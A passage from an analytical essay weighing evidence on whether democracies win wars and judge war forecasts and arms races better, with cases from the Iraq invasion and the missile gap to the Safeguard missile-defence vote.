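Downes answered that the terms of a curved model can be statistically significant even when the true relationship is a straight line. He thought the right test was whether the curved model explained the results better than the linear one, and he found that the two did equally well, both on Reiter and Stam's original data and after he had added draws and joiners. He also pointed out that their book had used the linear model, as he had.

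Reiter's final answer, in 2011, was that this comparison is meant for researchers who have no theory about the shape of the relationship. He and Stam had proposed a curve in their book, so they needed a curved model to test it.

That is a fair reason to run the test, but not to rely on its result. The book set out both a linear and a curved version of the theory. Researchers who may claim success if either version is significant have two chances of a false positive. If each test carries a 5% risk, the combined risk is between 5% and 10%, depending on how closely the tests are related. If the curve also fits no better than the line, a result that appears only with the curve is weak evidence.

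Downes goes too far in the other direction when he says that democracies are no more likely to prevail when all outcomes are counted. His own estimates lean in their favour, but are too uncertain to show either that democracies have an advantage or that they have none.

### Other reasons democracies might win

Even if the advantage is real, it might come from something that usually accompanies elections, such as wealth. Lake thought democracy made states rich, but Desch finds more evidence that wealth leads to democracy. He also cites research showing that democracies are no better than other regimes at turning wealth into military power. Israel doesn't fit a simple wealth theory. In 1967 it beat its Arab opponents in six days, although its economy produced $3.6 billion a year and theirs together produced $16.1 billion. Democracy also remains significant in Model 4, which controls for capabilities,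 so wealth could explain the advantage only if it helped in some way that the measure of capabilities misses.

Education might be one such way. In the exchange published by Ball and colleagues, Downes cites Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long, who studied how many casualties each side inflicted and suffered in battle. When they controlled for human capital, meaning the population's skills, regime type no longer had a significant effect. Democracy could still help countries win wars by improving education, but it may contribute nothing if educated countries are simply more likely to become democratic.

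Reiter and Stam's evidence that democracies have better soldiers comes from a database of battles compiled for the US Army. When army historians checked 159 entries from eight battles in an early version, they judged 67% to be wrong and another 18% questionable. Reiter and Stam used a later version, for which a former project manager still expected error rates of 5% to 30%. They replied that mistakes made without democracy in mind should not favour democracies. That's true of random mistakes, but Desch, citing Brooks's *Making Military Might* (2003), raises another problem. The database's entry for "initiative" recorded which side went first, but Reiter and Stam took it to mean which side fought more aggressively and made better use of its opportunities. A large sample would not correct this mismatch. Brooks concluded that major conceptual and methodological weaknesses undermined the main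 findings of Reiter and Stam's book.

Democracies might also win because they fight in bigger or better coalitions. Desch doubts that democracies make especially good allies for each other. Wholly democratic alliances were only 3% of all alliances between 1920 and 1939 and 11% between 1946 and 1965, and the Sinai War is the only case he finds of one winning a war. Ajin Choi, in the first of the 2003 replies, presented evidence that democratic allies are more likely to win. She credited democracies' open institutions and the many people who must agree before they can change course, which presumably makes them more dependable partners.

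The two positions are compatible, since a democracy can be a useful member of an alliance that also includes a dictatorship. Model 4 already controls for allies, so allies can't explain all of its result. But they could explain much of the raw record of wars won, and a country that wins because its allies are powerful has not necessarily judged its chances well.

Evidence on the length of wars gives Reiter and Stam more support. Reiter cites Branislav Slantchev, who found that democracies win because they start short wars, and Hein Goemans, who found that democracies fight shorter wars than other states and mixed regimes fight longer ones. We would expect this pattern if democratic leaders pick easy targets, but also if they choose no better than other leaders and give up sooner. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how long the leaders had expected their wars to last.

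The results may not hold for other kinds of conflict either. Downes cites several studies finding that democracies are no better than other states at fighting insurgents, and possibly worse. Reiter points to two studies in which democracies were more likely to win the international crises they started. But Downes and Todd Sechser found that the main datasets of crises contain hardly any actual threats. In their own data on threats, democracies were no more likely than autocracies to get what they demanded. Reiter replies that his theory is about which wars democracies choose, and doesn't predict that their threats will be more effective. That reply is fair, but it means the evidence for his theory comes mainly from a small number of conventional wars.

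### Winning and not losing

The critics cast more doubt on the claim that democracies win wars than on the claim that they avoid losing them. Desch mostly recodes victories as draws, not defeats, and Downes's result depends partly on draws that were missing from the original test. The best-supported version of the finding is that democracies have rarely suffered outright defeat in conventional wars they started. They plausibly also win such wars more often than autocracies do, since most estimates point that way, but the evidence is too limited and too sensitive to coding to be confident of this.

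The statistics also don't establish that elections are the reason. Reiter and Stam believe elected leaders avoid defeat by attacking only when the odds are good, but a leader who starts a foolish war can also avoid defeat by settling for a draw once the casualties mount. That leader may have been just as overconfident as a dictator who keeps fighting until he loses.

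## Does open debate correct leaders' false confidence in victory?

Fear of losing office can make leaders demand better odds before they attack, but it doesn't help them estimate those odds. Reiter and Stam argue that open societies help leaders do so through a "marketplace of ideas". Their argument depends on a free press, an opposition able to check the government's claims, and officers who can give unwelcome advice. Any of these may fail in the months before a war.

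### What each would have to deliver

A free press helps only if reporters find estimates that differ from the government's and publish them prominently before the decision. The most important estimates are of how long the war will last, what it will cost and what will happen after the enemy's army collapses. Exposing a false claim about the enemy's weapons is valuable, but readers may still misjudge the odds of victory.

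To correct leaders' false confidence, opposition politicians need to see the evidence, which is often secret, and have the time and expertise to judge it. They also need a reason to object. If they expect a quick and popular victory, opposing the war seems likely to lose them the next election.

Officers have to say what they really think to someone who can act on it. Reiter thinks elected leaders can tolerate such candour partly because they have little fear of a coup.

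Reiter expects leaders to consult others partly to learn and partly to get political cover in case the war goes badly. Congress voted for war with Iraq in January 1991, and George H. W. Bush later wrote that the result had lifted his fear of impeachment. Others can provide this cover by agreeing with the president, without checking his forecast of victory.

### The forecasts for Iraq

In 2003 George W. Bush's administration correctly expected to defeat Iraq's army quickly. The invasion began on 20 March, and American forces took Baghdad within three weeks. The administration's forecasts of what would happen afterward were much less accurate.

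| | Administration's forecast | Dissenting forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | $50–60 billion (Mitch Daniels, budget director) | $100–200 billion (Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser) | About $815 billion by 2014 |
| Troops for the occupation | No more than for the invasion (Paul Wolfowitz, deputy defence secretary) | Several hundred thousand (General Eric Shinseki, army chief of staff) | About 170,000 American troops at the peak, in 2007 |
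| Duration | Probably under six months (Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary) | Many years (33 scholars of international relations) | Almost nine years |

Rumsfeld was probably thinking only of the campaign against Saddam Hussein's army, which did end within six months. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died before the United States withdrew in December 2011. The Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion in funding for the Iraq war.

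The dissenters did better, but even Lindsey's highest figure was a quarter of the eventual cost. Nobody can say whether Shinseki's force would have kept order, because the United States never sent one that large. The scholars came closest, warning in a September 2002 newspaper advertisement that the United States would have to occupy and police Iraq for many years. They included Desch and Chaim Kaufmann. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) explains in detail why the debate over the war failed.

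The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office also published estimates that September. It put the cost of an occupation at $1 billion to $4 billion a month but gave no total, because it could not say how long the occupation would last. Legislators therefore had a reasonable idea of the monthly cost but still needed to seriously debate the duration.

Shinseki might have started a debate, but he gave his troop estimate only on 25 February 2003, when a senator asked for it at a hearing. Congress had authorised the war four months earlier, and the invasion was three weeks away. Two days later, Wolfowitz told another committee that the estimate was "wildly off the mark". Shinseki served out his term until June, but other officers had seen his superiors publicly rebuke him for answering a senator's question.

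Congress asked few hard questions before it voted to authorise force against Iraq. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002. According to Kaufmann, none of them questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or his supposed nuclear threat. In October, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted for the authorisation.

Newspapers published some doubts before the war. On 9 October 2002, just before Congress voted to authorise force, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that some officials doubted the evidence on Iraq. Television news rarely aired such doubts. Kaufmann cites a study of two weeks of evening news in early 2003, in which more than half of the 393 people quoted were American officials. Only 4%, or about 16 people, were Americans who expressed scepticism.

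Sceptics also struggled to get a hearing in Washington's think tanks, according to a book passage by Stefan Halper and Jonathan Clarke that a blogger reproduced in *Selling the Iraq War* (kwharbaugh, 2005). Halper and Clarke name Shinseki, Lindsey and Brent Scowcroft, the elder Bush's national security adviser, among the few prominent people who spoke out.

### Why the debate failed

Kaufmann focuses mainly on the claim that Iraq was an extreme threat. He argues that the information needed to refute nearly all of the administration's case was available before the war. He mentions the forecasts of a short, cheap occupation only in a note, where he says that they went virtually unchallenged and that this makes it hard to know whether a serious debate would have changed people's minds.

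Exaggerating a threat is a different error from exaggerating the chance of victory. In the formula for required odds, if victory brings a gain of 1 and defeat brings a loss of 1, a war is worth starting at odds above 0.50. If people come to believe that the enemy will attack and that staying at peace would therefore bring a loss of 0.5, the required odds fall to 0.25. They may then support a war they would otherwise have rejected, even if they judge the chance of victory correctly.

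In Kaufmann's account, the administration first shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans. Before 2002, the debate had been about whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators favour containing Saddam and 40 favour overthrowing him. If 25 of the 60 are unsure that containment would stop a terrorist attack, the new focus could lead them to join the 40 and form a majority of 65, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether containment protects Iraq's neighbours.

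Because the administration controlled the intelligence, outsiders struggled to answer the new question. Shortly before Congress voted, the administration published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, State Department analysts concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not meant for a nuclear programme. The public did not see these dissents until July 2003.

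Secrecy explains the public's ignorance of the full estimate better than it explains Congress's, because members could have read it in a secure room. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary, though more have since said they did.

The White House also has more authority on national security than any of its critics. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over international weapons inspectors by 52% to 36%. An opposition party might have offset some of this advantage, but the Democrats were split on the new question, and many of them feared looking weak. Without prominent opponents to quote, journalists had less disagreement to report. Kaufmann thinks the shock of the September 2001 attacks also made people less sceptical, but he regards his other causes as permanent features of American politics.

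Going by the polls he cites, the administration had fewer people to persuade than his argument implies. Support for an invasion was already about 50% in August 2002, when it began its public campaign. Support rose to 66% by March 2003, and those 16 points may well have mattered in Congress.

Ronald Krebs answered Kaufmann in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005). According to the political science blog post *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), he argued that the administration's opponents could not have won once it had decided on war. Krebs and Patrick Jackson call the general process "rhetorical coercion", in which one side frames an issue so that the other has no publicly acceptable reply. If Krebs is right, releasing the forty dissents would have embarrassed the administration but not stopped it.

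Others doubt that Iraq was unusual. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a long tradition of politicians overstating their case when they prepare the public for sacrifice, and gives an example from 1947. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains this habit by arguing that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy so thinly that few people organise against it, while the groups that benefit have good reason to exaggerate threats.

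Few Democrats disputed the forecast of an easy victory in Iraq. A contributor to The National Interest's *Deception and the Iraq War* says this was because they believed it. Democrats expected a short, decisive war and did not want to oppose another successful one. Most of them had voted against the Gulf War in 1991, which ended in a quick victory.

An opposition that shares the government's overconfidence can't correct it, however much intelligence it sees about the enemy's weapons. This seems to me the most important answer to Kaufmann on confidence in victory.

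### Deference and secrecy

Reiter defends the marketplace of ideas but concedes that civilians may defer too readily to people with military experience and that governments sometimes plan wars in secret.

His example of deference is Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister and a former general, wanted to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization. On 10 May the cabinet voted 11 to 7 for a reduced version of his plan, but the prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought the majority too small and held off. On 3 June Palestinian gunmen badly wounded Israel's ambassador in London. The cabinet then voted 14 to 2 for an invasion that was supposed to go forty kilometres into Lebanon and avoid a fight with Syria.

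The shooting made ministers angrier but gave them no information about how an invasion would go. Sharon's deputy, Mordechai Zippori, a former brigadier general, warned Begin and the cabinet that the plan would lead to war with Syria. They ignored him. Israel invaded on 6 June, and by 9 June the cabinet had approved an attack on Syrian missile batteries.

Reiter thinks Sharon could steer the debate because Begin and other ministers lacked military expertise. If so, a correct warning from a qualified person was not enough, even though the ministers heard it before they decided. They had to choose between two former generals and probably could not judge the matter for themselves. Public opinion did not act as a check either. In one poll that June, 77% of Israelis called the war definitely justified, though support fell as the army became bogged down.

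The Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961 shows what can happen when there is hardly any debate. About 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles went ashore to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The planners had kept the operation secret even from the CIA's own analysts. Before the landing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that it had a "fair" chance of success. An officer who worked on their review later said "fair" meant about a 30% chance, but Kennedy's advisers took it as encouragement.

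Shortly before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the New York Times toned down a report on the Cuban exiles' preparations. Kennedy later told one of its editors that he wished the paper had printed more, because it might have saved him from a colossal mistake. Fuller coverage would at least have given the plan's critics an opportunity to ask what the Joint Chiefs meant when they gave it a "fair" chance of success.

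Reiter distinguishes this kind of covert action, for which leaders may hope to deny responsibility, from an open war planned in secret. Voters learn about an open war as soon as it starts, so the leader still has reason to fear defeat. Secret planning should therefore preserve the leader's caution but make their estimate of the chance of winning less accurate. It can also raise that chance by allowing a surprise attack. A leader might sensibly accept a less accurate estimate in exchange for surprise, but could not then rely on their own confidence to judge whether the exchange was worth it.

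Reiter says democracies usually debate war openly. He lists eight American decisions between 1898 and 2003 as examples, and cites research that found democracies other than Israel are less likely than other states to mobilise secretly in a crisis. But his list includes the invasion of Iraq, and he says elsewhere that the evidence for that war was not debated openly enough. A country can also debate a war for months and pay little attention to how it will end.

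### What Putin heard about Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was as serious a misjudgement as the occupation of Iraq, and Vladimir Putin did not face free elections. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, used Ukrainian military data to reconstruct Russia's plan and concluded that Russia had expected to overrun the country in ten days and annex it by August. The war was still going on more than three years later.

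Accounts of what Putin's advisers told him are uncertain, because most come from unnamed officials or from governments that oppose him. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Russia's security service, the FSB, had told the Kremlin to expect Ukraine's government to fall quickly, although the FSB's own polling suggested that Ukrainians would resist. In March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about the army's poor performance because they were afraid to tell him the truth. That statement was about advice given during the war, but the same fear would also distort advice given before it.

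Russians could see some of this fear on television three days before the invasion, when Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief for hesitating over an answer in a meeting about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Reiter would expect this kind of behaviour to ruin the information a leader receives.

Accurate warnings still appeared in Russia. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, published an article that February arguing that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia could not win quickly. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, publicly opposed an invasion. Accurate forecasts were therefore published in both Moscow and Washington before each government went to war. No Russian institution could have used them to stop Putin, but Congress could have refused to authorise Bush's war and chose not to.

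Like Putin, American analysts underestimated Ukrainian resistance, even though they worked under free institutions. US officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days, and in March 2022 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. He could admit this safely, which should help his agency learn from the error.

### The attacks on Iran

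In June 2025, two democracies started wars with very little public debate. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel's security cabinet approved its attack in secret, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the operation would last as many days as it took. President Trump did not ask Congress to vote on the bombing. His director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but Trump said she was wrong.

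The fighting stopped after twelve days. Trump said that the American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Seventeen months after the strikes, Iran had still not allowed international inspectors into the bombed sites, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to CBS News' *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites*. Without inspections, public debate cannot settle which estimate was right.

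On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump predicted a war of four to five weeks, and ABC News' *US marks 6 months of war with Iran* (2026) contrasted his forecast with the six months that had passed by late August. The size of his error depends on which date counts as the war's end. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, about five to nine weeks after the war began. On 15 June, just over 15 weeks in, Trump announced that he had signed a document formally ending the war, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). On 8 July he declared the ceasefire over, as CBS News reported in *Trump says ceasefire with Iran is over*, and fighting resumed.

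By 10 November, 36 weeks after the first attack, Trump was calling the war "effectively over", the Swedish news service Omni reported in *Trump*. The next day Iran denied that talks had resumed, Omni reported, and tankers were still catching fire near the Strait of Hormuz. As with Iraq, the leader's forecast was closer to the length of the opening campaign than to the time it would take to reach a settlement.

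The American campaign had cost about $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to Daily Sabah's *US Iran war costs reach $48.3B, excluding damaged base repairs*. That excludes repairs to American bases, which outside estimates put at $5 billion to $15 billion. Nearly nine months into the war, a Pentagon nominee told senators that he had no figure for the repairs, and both the Republican chairman of the committee and a leading Democrat asked him to get one.

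Major Stephen Ramsbottom alleges that army leaders dismissed concerns about weak defences at a command post in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone killed six Americans within a day of the war's start. CBS News reported that he sent his complaint to Congress in November. The allegation is unproven and concerns one base, so it doesn't show whether anyone warned Trump that five weeks was too short.

### When debate improved the estimate

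The best evidence for the marketplace of ideas comes from officers' forecasts of battles against armies they had studied closely. Israeli commanders were rightly confident of beating Egypt in 1967. Reiter also credits American officers with a realistic view of Vietnam in 1965, although President Johnson escalated the war anyway. Forecasts about occupations, insurgencies and what an enemy will do after losing the first battles have been much less accurate. Officers have less relevant experience of these, and politicians often debate the threat instead.

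It also helped when people not yet convinced of a plan for war could block it. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister from late 1955, wanted to use force to reopen the Straits of Tiran, but his cabinet rejected the plan. In January 1956 ministers blocked his proposal to attack Sinai. By the time they approved an attack that October, Israel had French weapons and two powerful allies, and its army won quickly. The ministers may have refused as much for political reasons as for military ones, but their refusals delayed the war until Israel's odds were better.

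These conditions come from a handful of cases that scholars and journalists know mainly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often debate works. Kaufmann admits he cannot tell from Iraq alone whether it was an exception. Between December 1981 and May 1982, Begin or his ministers rejected or postponed four of Sharon's proposals for military action, including two versions of the plan to invade Lebanon, before they approved the war in June. Counting only the wars that happened would record one failure of debate and miss the four times it may have worked. To estimate how often it works, researchers would need a list of the wars that governments seriously considered, including those they abandoned, and what their advisers had forecast for each.

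## Did voters and legislatures restrain earlier arms and technology races?

Arms races leave a better record than wars do of what governments believed beforehand. A government that wants more battleships or missiles usually has to say how many its rival will have by a certain date, and someone can later count them. Famous forecasts in Britain in 1909 and in the United States between 1957 and 1961 far overestimated the rival's numbers.

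These overestimates of the rival's strength made the country's chance of staying ahead look worse than it was, so they were the opposite of overconfidence. Fear of losing office does little to correct them, because a leader whom voters will punish for falling behind has a reason to believe the highest estimate.

### Eight battleships

Britain introduced the dreadnought, a large new type of battleship, in 1906, and in 1909 it aimed to have more of them than the next two naval powers combined. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had expected Britain to have 18 and Germany 13 by the spring of 1912. In late 1908 it learned that Germany was secretly ordering ships ahead of its published schedule, and it concluded that Germany would probably have 17 by 1912 and could have 21.

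Much of this intelligence was accurate, as Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Trevor Dawson, an arms executive and Admiralty informant, walked out on the ice beside a Danzig shipyard and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due for another month. At the end of March, Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted promising two contracts early but said he had only wanted a better price.

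The Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would finish ships early if it began them early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because one group of firms made almost all the armour and often delivered it late. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts.

The cabinet had to decide how many ships Britain should order in reply. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill, then the trade minister, doubted the Admiralty's figures. They thought four ships would be enough, while the Admiralty asked for six, according to Churchill's *The World Crisis*. The opposition took up a popular slogan, "We want eight and we won't wait", and moved to censure the government for neglecting the safety of the Empire. The motion failed by 218 votes, according to *The Navy*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. The government still ordered all eight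 ships.

Public pressure may not have been the main reason. Seligmann thinks the secret intelligence settled the matter in cabinet, and the admirals had also threatened to resign together. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, was committed to cutting defence spending when he took the job, but the reports seem to have sincerely changed his mind.

Politics probably mattered more for the last four ships. In March 1909 the prime minister had told Parliament that the only reason the government might need them was that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912. When McKenna confirmed the order in July, he also cited new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each (Hansard, *Shipbuilding naval policy*, 1909). An opposition speaker complained that even four more ships were too few. In 1911 a member asked McKenna why Britain had gone ahead if it accepted Germany's assurance that it would have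 no more than 13 dreadnoughts. McKenna replied that the answer was too long for question time (Hansard, 1911).

British ministers had already tried restraint. Over the previous three years they had started eight large armoured ships while Germany started eleven, hoping that Germany would slow down too. Germany did not, and the opposition then attacked the government for underfunding the navy. Nobody suffered much afterwards for the false alarm. Churchill maintained that he had been right about the numbers, but by the time the extra ships arrived he was running the navy and was very glad to have them.

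### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. Americans soon began to talk of a "missile gap". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces the idea to a comparison between the number of missiles the United States planned to build and mistaken estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have.

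The first, third and fourth estimates below come from an internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The second is from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, and is less reliable.

| Date of estimate | Source | Period covered | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence agencies jointly | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles |
| November 1959 | Head of Air Force intelligence | Mid-1961 | 250 missiles, 185 of them on launchers |
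| February 1960 | Intelligence agencies jointly | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

The February 1960 forecast was about six to twenty times too high, and according to the review, even the final count was somewhat high. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because defence planners needed something to plan against, and they reasoned that failing to find missile bases did not prove that there were none.

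Some officials did object. Army intelligence often argued for lower numbers, while the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, often argued for higher ones. In April 1960 a working group from several agencies reported that it could identify only one operational Soviet ICBM site. But the agencies did not publish their estimates or their disagreements. Politicians on both sides passed the general conclusions on to the public without the doubts.

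President Eisenhower tried to reassure the country, but he would not reveal what American spy planes had photographed, and many people did not believe him. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him on the differing estimates that July, and historians still argue about whether Kennedy ignored the truth because the issue was so useful to him. But he may have believed in the gap because the best official estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint forecast, was still 140 to 200 launchers at the time of the election.

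The 1960 election was so close that almost any issue could have decided it. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false missile gap also set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War. In January 1961, after voters had already chosen Kennedy, his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went through satellite photographs with his deputy and found no sign of the large Soviet launchers, according to CHISE's *Missile gap*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. McNamara said in February that there was no evidence of a big Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

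### The Senate and Safeguard

Safeguard was President Nixon's plan to protect American nuclear missiles with interceptors that would shoot down incoming warheads. Its supporters pointed to the multiple-warhead missiles they expected the Soviet Union to deploy. Its opponents' main charge this time was overconfidence about America's own technology. They said that Safeguard would not work, would cost several times the Pentagon's estimate and would endanger an arms agreement, as Papers Past reported in August 1969.

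A Senate committee approved the plan by only 10 votes to 7, and the losing side decided to publish a dissenting report. The Canadian ambassador told his government that most observers could not remember this happening over a major defence system, according to University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*. On 6 August 1969 the full Senate voted on three amendments, which Voteview (1969), a database of congressional votes, records:

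| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop both research on Safeguard and its deployment | 11 | 89 |
| Stop Safeguard but leave work on other missile defences alone | 50 | 50 |
| Allow research on missile defence but stop deployment | 49 | 51 |

An amendment fails on a tied vote, so Safeguard went ahead. Nearly all senators were willing to fund research into whether missile defence could work, but they split evenly on whether to build it before they knew. A year later, an attempt to strike $322.2 million for additional sites also failed, 47 to 52, according to Voteview.

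The Senate therefore came very close to restraining Safeguard but never quite did. A treaty with the Soviet Union, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972, did more by strictly limiting missile defences. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, a deputy defence secretary called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreement. If he was right, senators who wanted to slow the arms race nearly gave up the bargaining chip that helped to slow it. But he was defending his own department's project, and the Soviet Union may have wanted limits anyway.

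The Army finished only one Safeguard missile defense site, in North Dakota, and Congress shut it down within months of its becoming fully operational in 1975. Opponents were right that Safeguard was poor value, though nobody learned whether it would have worked in a war.

### The supersonic airliner

Congress went further with a civilian project, an airliner that Boeing was developing mostly at public expense to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. It was designed to fly at 1,800 miles an hour. Airlines had ordered 122 of the American aircraft, but Boeing's original design proved too heavy and complex, according to HistoryLink. Costs rose, and campaigners warned about noise and damage to the atmosphere. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, claimed that the aircraft would thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer.

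The Senate voted in December 1970 to cut the SST programme's funds, but a compromise with the House kept the programme going until March. The House then voted 215 to 204 against further funding, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Nixon personally lobbied wavering senators, but on 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that the administration tried to revive the project in May but lost by 58 to 37.

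The rivals carried on and gained little from it. A Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. The aircraft did not carry passengers until November 1977, and the Soviet Union withdrew it after a fatal accident less than a year later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Concorde stayed in service from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it and only 14 aircraft entered regular service.

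The United States evidently lost very little by coming second, or by not competing at all. Congress had some luck, because oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and made fast aircraft that burned a lot of fuel even harder to sell. Boeing's design was larger than Concorde, so Concorde's poor sales do not prove that Boeing's aircraft would have failed. Proxmire's warning about skin cancer remained untested because so few supersonic airliners flew. But the backers' case depended on airlines wanting these aircraft in large numbers, and almost no airlines did.

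### The bomb that Congress paid for

Congress could not make a similar judgement about the atomic bomb, because most of its members did not know that the project existed. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, President Roosevelt tentatively approved the project in October 1941 after meeting with his vice-president and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush. Five men were then mainly responsible for broad policy: Bush, another scientist, the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff.

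The War Department at first paid for the Manhattan Project from money that Congress had voted for army engineering and for speeding up production. In a memorandum, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions, to explain why they needed such large sums. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders about a year before. Patterson added that members had also heard a good deal about the project from constituents.

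The congressional leaders' main contribution was to pass $800 million without telling their colleagues what it was for. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew, according to a reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman, then a senator, began asking about the spending, but Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman did not know enough to ask whether the race was necessary.

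The Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated Germany's nuclear programme. The Allies feared a German bomb until 1944, when an intelligence mission found that German scientists had made little progress towards one, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because its original purpose no longer applied. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

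Secrecy had a strong justification in wartime, and a fully informed Congress would very likely have approved the project in 1942. It is doubtful that Congress would have stopped the project in late 1944, with the war against Japan still going on. But Congress never had to consider the question, so no one outside the project's small circle made a formal decision in response to the discovery about Germany.

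### Do democracies spend less on arms?

These five cases are famous partly because they were unusual, so research on many countries gives a better idea of whether accountability normally restrains military spending. In *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation*, Fordham and Walker (2005) found that democracies spend a smaller share of national income on their armed forces, as liberals have long claimed. *Bearing the Defense Burden, 1886-1989* found the same in a century of data. A panel study of up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000 also links democracy to lower military spending, and suggests that democracy causes the lower spending rather than the reverse.

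If democracies spend less on their militaries on average, the spread of democracy might ease arms races, a possibility that Blum (2020) raises. But *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021) found that democracies spend considerably less than other states only when they see no significant threat from abroad. Democracies that do see such a threat, which matter most for arms races, spend no less than other states.

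An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that without a foreign threat democracies spend 2% of national income on arms and autocracies spend 4%, and that under threat both spend 6%. If a quarter of each group is under threat, democracies average 3% and autocracies 4.5%. The average gap is 1.5 percentage points, but there is no gap among the threatened countries, which are the most likely to be in an arms race.

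The evidence on threats is not entirely consistent. In the study of 1886 to 1989, rivalries with other states no longer had a statistically significant effect on spending once the researchers controlled for domestic politics and economics. But that study tested whether rivalry raises spending in general, not whether it cancels the restraint that democracy brings. If the restraint depends on how threatened a country feels, an exaggerated report about a rival could remove it, as probably happened in Britain in 1909.

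### What the public could check

The cases differ in whether outsiders could check the disputed forecast and in what the public feared.

| Case | Disputed forecast | Could the public check it? | Main public fear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | German ships in 1912 | Hardly | Falling behind | Britain built all eight |
| Missile gap | Soviet missiles in 1961 | No | Falling behind | The scare lasted past the election |
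| Safeguard | American interceptors | To a large extent | Both failure and falling behind | The Senate narrowly approved it |
| Supersonic airliner | American costs and sales | Yes | Cost, noise and pollution | Congress ended it |
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb | No | None, as the public did not know | The United States built it |

Legislators resisted most when they could examine the forecast and when the public worried about the project itself. These two conditions tend to go together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. American scientists and economists could study an American interceptor or airliner and argue about it openly, but only spies and satellites could count Soviet missiles. A mistake about a rival is therefore harder to check and more frightening.

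The stakes also differed. Supporters of the airliner warned about falling behind too, but losing that race meant losing sales and jobs, not a war. Safeguard is the most informative case because it concerned national survival, and half the Senate still voted to stop it after a long public argument about whether it would work. Fear of a rival does not always keep people from opposing a weapon they doubt, at least when they can see the evidence.

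Publishing a more accurate estimate may not calm an arms race unless the frightened side has reason to believe the source. In March 1909 the German government publicly said it would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts in 1912, which was much closer to the truth than the Admiralty's estimate of 17. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early, and the British did not trust him. The British navy's senior admiral, John Fisher, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

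## Does punishing leaders make a race safer or more dangerous?

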